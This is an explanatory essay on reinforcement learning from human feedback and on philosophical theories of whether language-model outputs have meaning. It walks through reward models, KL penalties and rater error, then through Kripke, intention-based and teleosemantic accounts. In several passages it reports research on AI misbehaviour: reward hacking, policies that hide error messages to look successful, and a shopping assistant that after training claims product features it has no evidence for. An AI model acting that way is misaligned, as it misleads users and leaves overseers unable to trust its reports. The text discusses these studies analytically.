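# What a Language Model's Outputs Are About When a Reward Model Trains It

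## How a reward model comes between human judgement and a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their developers want the text to be accurate, helpful and harmless. These properties are hard to write down as a formula that a computer could maximise, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers is better and fit a second model, called the reward model, to the choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, called the score, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

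Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In its usual form for language models, no human reads most of the answers that the model produces during the last stage of training, and a score from the reward model replaces the human's judgement. When a chatbot trained this way replies that a vaccine is safe, is the sentence about the vaccine, what raters think of vaccines, or the score? And which of the three is the behaviour that produced the sentence aimed at?

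### Pretraining, then three steps

A language model is first pretrained on a large body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a small change to its parameters makes the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining favours true or useful text only so far as such text tends to come next. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, produces two sentences on Bush and his dates in office, and stops.

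Developers call that further training post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the recipe that later work treats as standard, which they used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts so that the pretrained model GPT-3 could learn by imitation to answer a request instead of continuing it. Three more steps followed this imitation training.

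For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a rating, and it records only that the contractor ranked one answer above another.

Ouyang and colleagues then built the reward model from a language model already trained on the contractors' examples. They changed its last layer so that it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They trained it to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one, with the gap between the two numbers representing how probable the choice was.

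In the last step the language model becomes, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. There is a brake. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training raises, on average, is

score(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

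where π is the probability that the policy now gives the answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to produce some answer, that answer loses β · log 8, or about 2.1β, from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. Developers pick β: a large value keeps the policy close to home, and a small one lets it chase the score. They want the brake because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

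Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Still, they describe the training as aligning the models to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

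As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of post-training. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers often use an automatic check instead of a reward model. No such check exists for much of what people ask a chatbot, including many questions about their health.

### From the world to the output

RLHF creates a chain that runs from the state of the world to a rater's belief about it, then to the rating, the reward model's score, and finally the policy's output. Each step after the first can faithfully reflect the one before it or fail to, regardless of whether the other steps do.

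Suppose a developer wants a model to answer health questions accurately. Accuracy is then the intended concept, the property that the outputs should have. One training prompt is "Can a flu jab give you flu?", and there are two candidate answers. The short answer is that it cannot, because the injected vaccine contains no live virus, though a sore arm or a mild fever is common. The longer, warmer answer is that many people do catch a light dose of flu from the jab, and that they should rest and be kind to themselves. The short answer is correct, regardless of how people or the reward model later score the two.

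**Belief.** The rater may not know which answer is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions from an online medical forum, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to grade the answers for accuracy. Lay participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. The low-accuracy group included many answers that the physicians had marked "maybe", so the participants were not always believing plain falsehoods. *But it sounded confident*, another study of users and medical chatbots, found that people generally recognised accurate advice and often, but not always, caught inaccurate advice. On this evidence, people's beliefs about which answers are right depend on the facts, but not reliably.

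Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the leak into a formula. Let λᵢ be how far a feature i is really present in what the system did, εᵢ how far the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator likes it. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ, but feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ

Suppose a rater of the flu question values accuracy at 2 points and warmth at 1. The short answer is accurate but not warm, so it is worth 2. The warm answer is inaccurate, so it is worth 1. A rater who believes the jab causes flu will instead score them 0 and 3. This rater rewards the wrong answer despite having exactly the same values as the developer. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, in which evaluators watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball because they thought it was holding the ball.

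Training can widen this kind of gap. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled raters who see only part of what a system does and choose by what they believe happened. If comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine what the raters observe, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one whose work looks best to them. They prove that when this policy is worse than the truly best one, it makes its results look better than they are, gives up some real performance to make a good impression, or does both. Their example is a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to the reward model learning from human approval, with no separate access to what is actually desirable. They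 count it among the problems that better RLHF cannot fully solve.

A rater can know which answer is right and still choose the other one if the instructions put another quality first. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor whose belief about flu jabs stayed the same might therefore have rated the same pair of answers in opposite ways at the two stages.

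The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters outside the groups 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so much of the models' error is probably due to disagreement among people. But a reward model can also be wrong where the raters were unanimous. If longer answers won most of the other comparisons, a long answer about the flu jab may score higher than a short one even though every rater preferred the short one.

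Even when the score favours the accurate answer, the policy may not give it. A large β may have kept the policy close to where it started, or the policy may never have produced the accurate answer in training, so the score had nothing to reinforce. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score in a way the developers would not endorse. The output then usually follows the score closely, but the score no longer matches something earlier in the process, such as human judgement.

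Failures can also cancel out. A rater who wrongly believes that the flu vaccine causes flu may still choose the accurate answer because it is shorter and quicker to read. So an accurate reply from the trained model is only weak evidence that every step behind it was sound.

### What a sentence is about and what the behaviour is aimed at

What a model learned from is a separate question from what its outputs are about. A broken chain in which the model learned from approval does not by itself show that the model's outputs are about approval.

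Consider a medical student who answers an examiner's question about vaccines with no thought except to pass. The answer is still about vaccines. If it is false, it is false because of how vaccines are, and a generous examiner cannot make it true. The same goes for "the injected flu vaccine contains no live virus" when a chatbot produces it. What the sentence is about, and what would make it correct, is its meaning, or content. What the behaviour in fact tracks is its target, and one finds the target by asking what would happen if the candidates came apart. Keep the vaccine as it is and change what raters think of it: does a model trained on their ratings now give a different answer? If it does, the behaviour has approval as its target, and the sentence is about vaccines all the same. (Nothing here requires that the model want anything. A target is a fact about what the behaviour follows.)

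*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the two differed. An AI assistant helped users choose among three products, and the experimenters controlled what information its instructions contained about a feature that the user wanted in the cheapest one. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that optimised for immediate user satisfaction.

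| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question about the feature. They conclude that the model had mostly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief, and the result comes from one small model with a training signal that was likely to cause problems. Even so, the figures in the bottom row count as errors only because the claims are about the product. If the claims had come to mean "this will please you", many of them would have been true.

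*Bullshit* here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. RLHF pushes a model towards truth wherever raters can recognise it and choose accordingly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore goes too far when it applies the term to RLHF in general and describes "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that training gives no push towards truth. The InstructGPT contractors took truthfulness into account, and the models that learned from them made things up about half as often. Even in the shopping experiment, the association between the assistant's information and its claims weakened but did not disappear, falling from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

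### Why anyone doubts that the outputs have meaning of their own

All of this assumes that the chatbot's sentence means something. It obviously does to a reader of English, but it is harder to say whether it would mean anything without a reader to interpret it.

Harnad (1990) named this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would find only more symbols, never a horse or a tree. Harnad argued that a computer that handles symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that whatever its symbols mean comes from the meanings in its users' heads. His remedy was to connect the most basic symbols to the senses through learned detectors for the features that distinguish, for example, horses from other things. He was writing about programs that follow explicit rules. Coelho Mollo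 and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models, which work on long lists of numbers, seem to face the same difficulty, with numbers leading only to more numbers.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages without ever having seen what they are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, or begs for help with an angry bear, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and Bender and Koller expected it to fail. As a prediction about behaviour, this now looks wrong, since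 current models do give plausible advice on catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus that the islanders may never detect. Its messages still seem to have no meaning apart from what the islanders read into them, and anyone who defends meaning in language models has to answer that intuition.

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and allowed that other kinds of training data might teach some meaning. Ratings are arguably another kind of data. A contractor who knows about flu vaccines and picks the accurate answer adds something that the octopus never got from its cable, though it is debatable whether this connects the policy to the vaccine or only to the contractor.

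Anyone settling such questions for a particular model needs to start with an account of meaning, because it determines what would count as a mistake by the model. They then need to collect ratings from people in a position to judge the intended concept, fit the reward model, validate it against held-out human judgements, and optimise the policy while watching for reward hacking. Finally, they need to test the trained policy on cases where the accurate answer, the answer raters favour and the answer the reward model scores highest differ. Somebody has to construct these cases because ordinary use supplies few clear ones. An accurate reply about a flu jab, for example, will often please the rater and score well too.

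## Choosing an account of what gives an output its meaning

Suppose a trained assistant answers the question about flu jabs with "The injected flu vaccine contains no live virus, so it cannot give you flu." Anyone who marks that sentence right or wrong assumes it is about a vaccine. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes it about a vaccine. They call a theory of what gives words and sentences their meaning a metasemantics. There are at least six for language models, most adapted from theories about people.

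An account of meaning that works well for "vaccine" may not work for the sentence's other words. "Virus" can mean a germ or a malicious program, and "it" could refer to the vaccine or the virus. "No" doesn't refer to any object, and who "you" refers to depends on the reader.

### Chains of use

The philosopher Saul Kripke held that a name refers to whatever it was first given to, through a chain of speakers who pass it on. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from the friends. Someone who picks up the name "Richard Feynman" this way can refer to the physicist while knowing almost nothing about him.

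Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, adapts an argument of Kripke's to show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to something. Martha has lived in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but it is still about him, and she can go on to ask who he is. So she can refer to Obama without having a correct description of him, and a language model's words could likewise refer to things despite the model's ignorance of the world.

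Kripke did require that whoever receives a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions at all, so they seem to fail this condition. He answers that the intention serves to keep later use continuous with earlier use, and that a model's design can do this instead, because pretraining makes the model use words as its training text does. After that, he thinks, a name keeps its reference unless the user forms an intention to use it differently. He extends the argument from names to many general terms, probably including "vaccine" and "virus".

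Mandelkern and Linzen reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They replied to the octopus argument that a model's inputs are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and that those histories determine what the words refer to whether or not the model has access to them. They left open whether a model needs some slight intention to belong to a community of speakers.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green accepts Koch's conclusion but not his argument for it. Koch's argument depends on models applying words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. But some of those texts record people describing a red ball in front of them, which a model without sight cannot do. The argument also doesn't cover words such as "no" and "all", which don't name anything. Green relies instead on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is producing words as words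 of a particular language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. An English speaker can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, and the words still mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, it would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

This account covers every word in the flu sentence and requires very little of the model, perhaps too little. Two languages could share a grammar but differ in what all their words mean, so sensitivity to grammar cannot by itself make an output English. The output is presumably English because the model got its words from English speakers, and that reintroduces something like Koch's chain.

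Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the chain itself. They allow that it suits names such as "Peano", but ask what the chain for "democracy" could lead back to, or what "here" picks out when a model produces it. They also point out that models work on tokens, and that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", the second of which has no history of referring to anything. Their objections rest on internalism, the view that words never refer by themselves and that people refer, using the models of the world in their minds. Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to check whether a model's text is true. They suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even though the model refers to nothing, in that the summary has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. That concession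 gives someone grading an assistant's answers most of what they need.

Koch treats pretraining as the essential step and mentions human feedback only as the last of three. But he adds that the continuity with human usage is contingent, because someone could train a system to deviate from it. If training on ratings moved a word far enough from its ordinary use, it could break the chain.

### Speakers' intentions and designers' intentions

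*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) reaches the most negative conclusion. Its first premise is that an expression means something on a given occasion only if its producer has the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that she said something false. So her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the other reading was more obvious.

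They argue more generally that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and that infinitely many languages could use the same ones. Conventions narrow down the possible meanings, but the speaker's intentions still have to pick out one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. These intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita has a concept that corresponds to the word and that this concept explains why she said it.

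The second premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons. Tokenisation doesn't preserve which strings carry meaning, and it gives "bat" the same numerical code in both senses. Training teaches a model only to predict tokens. And when Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on her beliefs about the subway, whereas a model uses statistics about strings. They conclude that the outputs are meaningless and that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to look like a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn a great deal from this pretence.

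The first premise is most convincing for ambiguous words and less convincing as a general rule. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) draws on Emma Borg's point that people's intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention without being necessary each time somebody follows it.

The second premise is harder to defend. "Bat" has a single code when it enters the model, but as Grindrod explains, later layers replace that first vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. Researchers have used the vectors inside BERT, an early language model, to recover information about which expressions refer to the same thing. This evidence removes one of the main reasons for saying that a model couldn't have beliefs about what words mean, though it doesn't establish that a model has them.

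Hattiangadi and Schoubye also misdescribe human feedback as a way of determining the "correct" completion of a sequence, so that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish". In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own answers, so there is no correct text for the policy to match. If a model's training history shows what it implicitly intends, as they assume, then a trained policy intends to write high-scoring answers. That still differs from intending to tell someone about a vaccine, so their conclusion could still be true, but it would need a different argument.

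Perhaps the intentions can come from somebody else. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that a model's words refer derivatively, through the intentions of its designers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to. Or take a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and a bank. An automatic message to "Samuel" refers to one of them and not the other, though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The designers of ChatGPT likewise meant it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. An identical system that came together by accident would produce no truths at all. (The paper also disputes Koch's account of training, partly on the strength of ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are poor evidence.)

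The designers' intention that matters to an output's meaning is that people should read it as ordinary English. Chatbot developers have that intention whatever they choose to reward, even though a reward model is one of the main ways they put their intentions into effect. It can't be right that an output has a truth value only when its designers successfully aimed at truth. On that view, when the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for immediate user satisfaction made claims about products, those claims were neither true nor false. A landlord who rigs a thermostat to show 70 degrees in a flat at 62 has still produced a false reading, because tenants are meant to read the display as a temperature.

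### Joining a language that already exists

Grindrod thinks much of this debate wrongly starts from theories of how minds come to have content. Because a chatbot produces language, he turns instead to theories of what it takes to use a language that other people have already set up.

One account comes from Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that circulates in a community. Producers can add to this information because they deal directly with the thing named, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and consumers use names in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are also consumers, and only ever consumers. He says they have plainly stored the relevant information, because they can rephrase it and expand on it, and even early pretrained models did fairly well at sorting names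 into people, places and organisations. He admits that he is changing the theory, since Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice, mostly to settle which of several meanings a word has. Without that intention, Grindrod needs another way to settle the meaning. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later conversation can help fix what an earlier word referred to. In the flu sentence, "vaccine" and "flu" arguably already settle the meaning of "virus".

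The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, holds that words and sentence forms survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, as statements do when they give hearers true beliefs. What a word means on a given occasion depends on this history, regardless of what is in the speaker's mind. The ant's trail isn't part of this history because the usefulness of the words played no part in producing it. Grindrod argues that usefulness did play a part in producing a language model's words, since the model has picked up on the factors that lead people to use a word. A program that looked only at the preceding word would not have picked up on them. He doesn't say how much a program must pick up before its words have meaning in this way, and he grants that the explanation works quite differently in people.

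Training on ratings adds something new to a word's history, because the policy learns to repeat phrases that raters liked. Some phrases might remain in its answers only because they please. But people have always repeated phrases because they please, and this doesn't stop a phrase from being about its subject. "What a lovely baby" is about the baby even when someone says it to please the parents.

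### Role in reasoning

In a 2022 reply to Bender and Koller, Piantadosi and Hill looked for meaning inside the system. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the theory that an expression gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning. The standard example is "and". Anyone who uses it to mean conjunction will infer the joined statement from two separate statements, and either of the two from the joined statement. On this theory, if a model reliably makes the same inferences, its "and" means what ours does. There is some evidence that models learn roles for other words too. In an early system that represented words as vectors, the vector from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the vector from "king" to "queen".

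Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the pattern for "and" also describes an AND-gate, an electrical component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. Nobody thinks the gate means conjunction. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if what fills the blanks already expresses something true or false, which is the point in dispute. The objection is weaker against a theory that combines roles with some link to the world. Roles alone may explain "no" in the flu sentence but still connect "vaccine" only to words like "needle" and "immunity", not to any vaccine.

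On this account, ratings could change meaning fairly directly, since they change what a model goes on to say. RLHF made the shopping assistant much more likely to say that a product had a feature when it had no information about that feature. If every such habit counted towards meaning, "has the feature" would now mean something weaker, and some of the apparent errors would be correct uses of the phrase in its new sense. A defender of the theory should deny that every habit counts. A dishonest car dealer says "it has new brakes" on no evidence, but the words keep all their links to stopping distances and repair bills, which is why the lie helps sell the car. We should conclude that ratings have changed the meaning of "has the feature" only if they have also disturbed links of this kind.

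### Copies, and names that nobody has used before

A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's book means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a language model's outputs have derived meaning in a somewhat similar way, partly because the training text was meaningful and partly because the process that produces outputs from it tends to keep them intelligible to someone who knows the language.

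Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original, but they reject the comparison with a language model. A copy keeps its meaning only if the copying process preserves it, and they argue that a language model's training is not sensitive to meaning at all. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose written text has the same statistics as ours. A model trained on that text would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, and would produce the same outputs.

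This is hard to fault for pretraining alone, but it stops working when raters are involved. Suppose that in English* the flu sentence means that the jab is full of live virus. A well-informed English rater chooses the sentence and a well-informed English* rater rejects it, so the two communities fit different reward models, which train different policies. One could design English* so that every sentence kept its truth value, and then the ratings might not change, but that case is much stranger than the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. Ratings therefore make a policy's choice of sentences depend partly on what the sentences mean, but they don't give the sentences that meaning, since the raters had to understand them first.

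The copying account has more difficulty with names that appear in no human text. Suppose an assistant sorting patient records finds twelve people with the same unusual rash after an injection and calls it "Varley's rash", a name it has not copied from anyone. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise this difficulty, which they call the novel reference problem. They observe that it would go away if models had beliefs and intentions of their own, but then models would be more than copiers. A simpler solution may be that, as Koch notes, a model could use a description to introduce a name, which users could then pick up. The description "the rash that these twelve patients share" consists entirely of inherited words and picks out the rash. It is less clear whether the assistant or the first doctor to adopt the name has done the naming. Grindrod's version of Evans's account suggests that it is the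 doctor, since it treats models only as consumers of names.

### Contents that no human language expresses

All these accounts concern whether a model's words mean what ours do. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that they might mean something else. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic records to find out why lifespans are falling in a town. It identifies a factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. Human languages may have no word for this factor. They argue that even a system that produces English sentences could be using the words to express contents of its own.

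The way a model gets its contents could be alien too. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a deliberately odd example, that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. For an assistant trained with RLHF, the reward model is a more natural candidate for what determines meaning, since its scores shape the answers directly. Perhaps the flu sentence means that this answer will score well.

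Cappelen and Dever offer a test for such ideas. Someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals lie, has to explain why crystals should fix a meaning at all. The explanation has to start from what contents are for, such as assessing whether a speaker or system has got something right. The score reading does badly on this test. If every sentence means that it will score well, then the flu sentence and "Paris is in France" have the same content, and nobody could use that content to explain why the assistant produced one and not the other. One could refine the idea so that the flu sentence means that raters would accept that the vaccine contains no live virus. But this new meaning contains the ordinary one, because without it the raters would have nothing to accept.

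So approval is a poor candidate for what an assistant's English sentences mean. Cappelen and Dever's warning applies more strongly to categories inside the model. A policy trained to be harmless might sort requests by a feature that only partly overlaps with harm, and an instruction to avoid harm would then not have its intended meaning for the policy.

### Testing whether meaning comes before ratings

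| Account | What the flu sentence is about | Where the account struggles | What ratings could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of use (Koch) | The vaccine | "No", "you" | Reference, if they pulled usage far from human usage |
| Speakers' intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Nothing, until a reader interprets it | Models' use of context | Nothing, unless they gave the model communicative intentions |
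| Designers' intentions | The vaccine, derivatively | Systems rewarded for pleasing | Little, if developers still mean people to read the output as English |
| An existing language (Grindrod) | The vaccine | Choosing between senses of a word | Which phrases survive, rarely what they mean |
| Role in reasoning (Piantadosi and Hill) | "No" has its usual meaning, "vaccine" perhaps not | Contact with the world | Meaning, if they altered enough inferences |
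| Inheritance (Lederman and Mahowald) | The vaccine, as in human text | Newly coined names | Which sentences appear, not what they mean |
| Alien contents (Cappelen and Dever) | Possibly something no human could say | Showing that the contents are contents | Possibly everything |

For familiar words, most accounts on which a model's sentences have meaning imply that the meaning is there before anyone rates an answer. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models without RLHF already produce text that seems meaningful, and Grindrod doubts that such a marginal stage of training could determine whether text has meaning. More simply, a rater who is asked which answer is more accurate has to interpret each answer before choosing. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who find no meaning in the output, can accept that the rater interprets an answer before rating it.

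The rule has exceptions. Suppose developers let an assistant put a green dot beside some of its answers and tell raters that the dot marks strong evidence. The raters prefer dots on answers that sound confident, so the policy learns to put them there. On the causal and designer accounts, the dot means strong evidence because the developers said so, and many of the dots are false. On Millikan's account, the dot's meaning is less clear, because the policy reproduces it for the reassurance it gives, and the dot has no earlier history to outweigh this. If the developers had never assigned the dot a meaning and the policy had just come to use it during training, there would be little besides the ratings from which to determine its meaning. A developer who introduces such a label should therefore write down what it means before collecting any ratings, and check its use against that definition.

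Ratings might also slowly change what existing words mean by changing how the public uses them. "Beg the question" once meant only to assume what is in dispute. As Green recounts, so many people misused it to mean "raise the question" that it now means that as well. A single speaker can't cause such a change, but Grindrod allows that even a consumer of a practice can alter it with enough influence, and a widely used chatbot might have enough. If raters kept rewarding "clinically proven" for any treatment with a study behind it, and readers began using the phrase that way, it could come to mean no more than that, though the assistant's early uses would still have been mistakes.

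None of this settles what goes on inside the policy. The flu sentence is in English, which has a long history and millions of speakers, but the internal state that led the policy to produce it belongs to no public language, and no rater ever read it.

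## Whether training on ratings ties a model to the world or to its raters

Anyone who claims that a state inside a language model represents a vaccine has to explain what makes it do so. Philosophers face the same problem with animals, whose brain states seem to be about things even though nobody reads them. Many answer with teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents something because evolution or learning kept it for carrying information about that thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue on this basis that training on ratings can connect a model's states to the world. Their critics reply that such training connects those states at most to the raters.

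### From causes to functions

If a state represented whatever caused it, as smoke carries information about fire, it could never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives this standard objection to explaining representation by causation alone. Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that she has mistaken the fox for a cat. But if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake.

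Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but animals still have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the function and thumping is a side effect. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it damaged. Likewise, if evolution or learning kept a state because it correlated with cats, the state has the function of indicating cats even when only a fox is there. This kind of function is a fact about history that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or imply that anyone ought to do anything.

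Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from these theories. Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for. The informational condition is that a state of the system carries information about the thing, and that the system uses the state for that reason. Tree rings don't meet this condition, because the tree doesn't use the information they carry about its age. The historical condition is that selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions. They sometimes respond to the edges of an illusory triangle, which counts as misrepresentation because evolution kept them for detecting real edges.

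### Which link the frog represents

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, which it eats, but it also strikes at a pellet if an experimenter flicks one past. Whether the frog's brain state is mistaken in that case depends on what the state is about, and teleosemanticists disagree about that.

Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the frog's state to catch prey. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when this mechanism did its job and so helped frogs survive. There had to be food, so the state means that food is present, and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, and the call is true when running into trees would help them survive.

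Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system can respond to. That system has never been able to detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is present. The pellet is all of those things, so the frog has seen it correctly, and its failure to get food is bad luck. A brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand does misrepresent what it sees.

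One could also ask why the frog's state isn't about light, since the fly affects the frog only through the pattern of reflected light on its retina, and evolution favoured frogs that responded to such patterns. Fred Dretske raised the same question about bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above the water leads them upward instead, and they die. One could say that their magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was, or that they correctly represented the local magnetic field, which no longer pointed towards the mud.

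Two proposed solutions are useful for thinking about ratings. Dretske suggested that a state is about the distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways of detecting it. There is then no fixed list of nearer signals for the state to be about, and the distant thing is what they have in common. Neander's solution uses the order of means and ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a state R represents a distant cause C, and not a nearer cause P, if

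1. selection favoured producing R in response to C, and
2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to P, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Frogs respond to light in order to catch flies, not the reverse. Philosophers still dispute whether either solution works, but most agree that a theory is mistaken if it implies that we see only our own retinas.

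### How post-training could give a state its function

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with the informational condition, which they consider the easier one. People's texts carry traces of the world they live in, so a model trained on those texts has states that carry information about vaccines, though only through the people who wrote about them. Much human knowledge is also second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their words still refer to it when they talk about it.

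The historical condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to produce the next token, and the right token to predict may not be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this from an ultimate function, which is something the model achieves by producing tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They need to show that training can select for ultimate functions.

Their main argument uses the simplified case of a pretrained model that can already follow instructions. Judges compare pairs of its answers and rank them only on which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Training strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the relevant facts.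 The states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information. Since they also help cause the model's outputs, the outputs are about the world too, whether or not anybody interprets them.

In the flu example, suppose that pretraining has left the model with one state that correlates with what flu vaccines do to people and another that correlates with the stories people tell about them. The judges keep preferring the accurate answer, so training increases the influence of the first state, which now has the function of tracking what flu vaccines do. If that state later leads the model to say that the nasal flu vaccine contains no live virus, the state misrepresents the vaccine, which does contain live, weakened virus.

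This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that often makes things up can still have states about the world, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, since an answer helps or harms someone only if certain things happen outside the text. But they limit the claim about accuracy to the subjects where raters emphasised accuracy.

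The simplified case also assumes that the judges rank answers by truth, but real raters can only rank them by what they believe to be true.

### Othello, and a capital that moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) also argue, "more tentatively", that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are many more descriptions of situations than situations, so a model that works out the situation behind a text can predict the next word with fewer parameters than one that memorises texts. Training should therefore favour the model that works out the situation.

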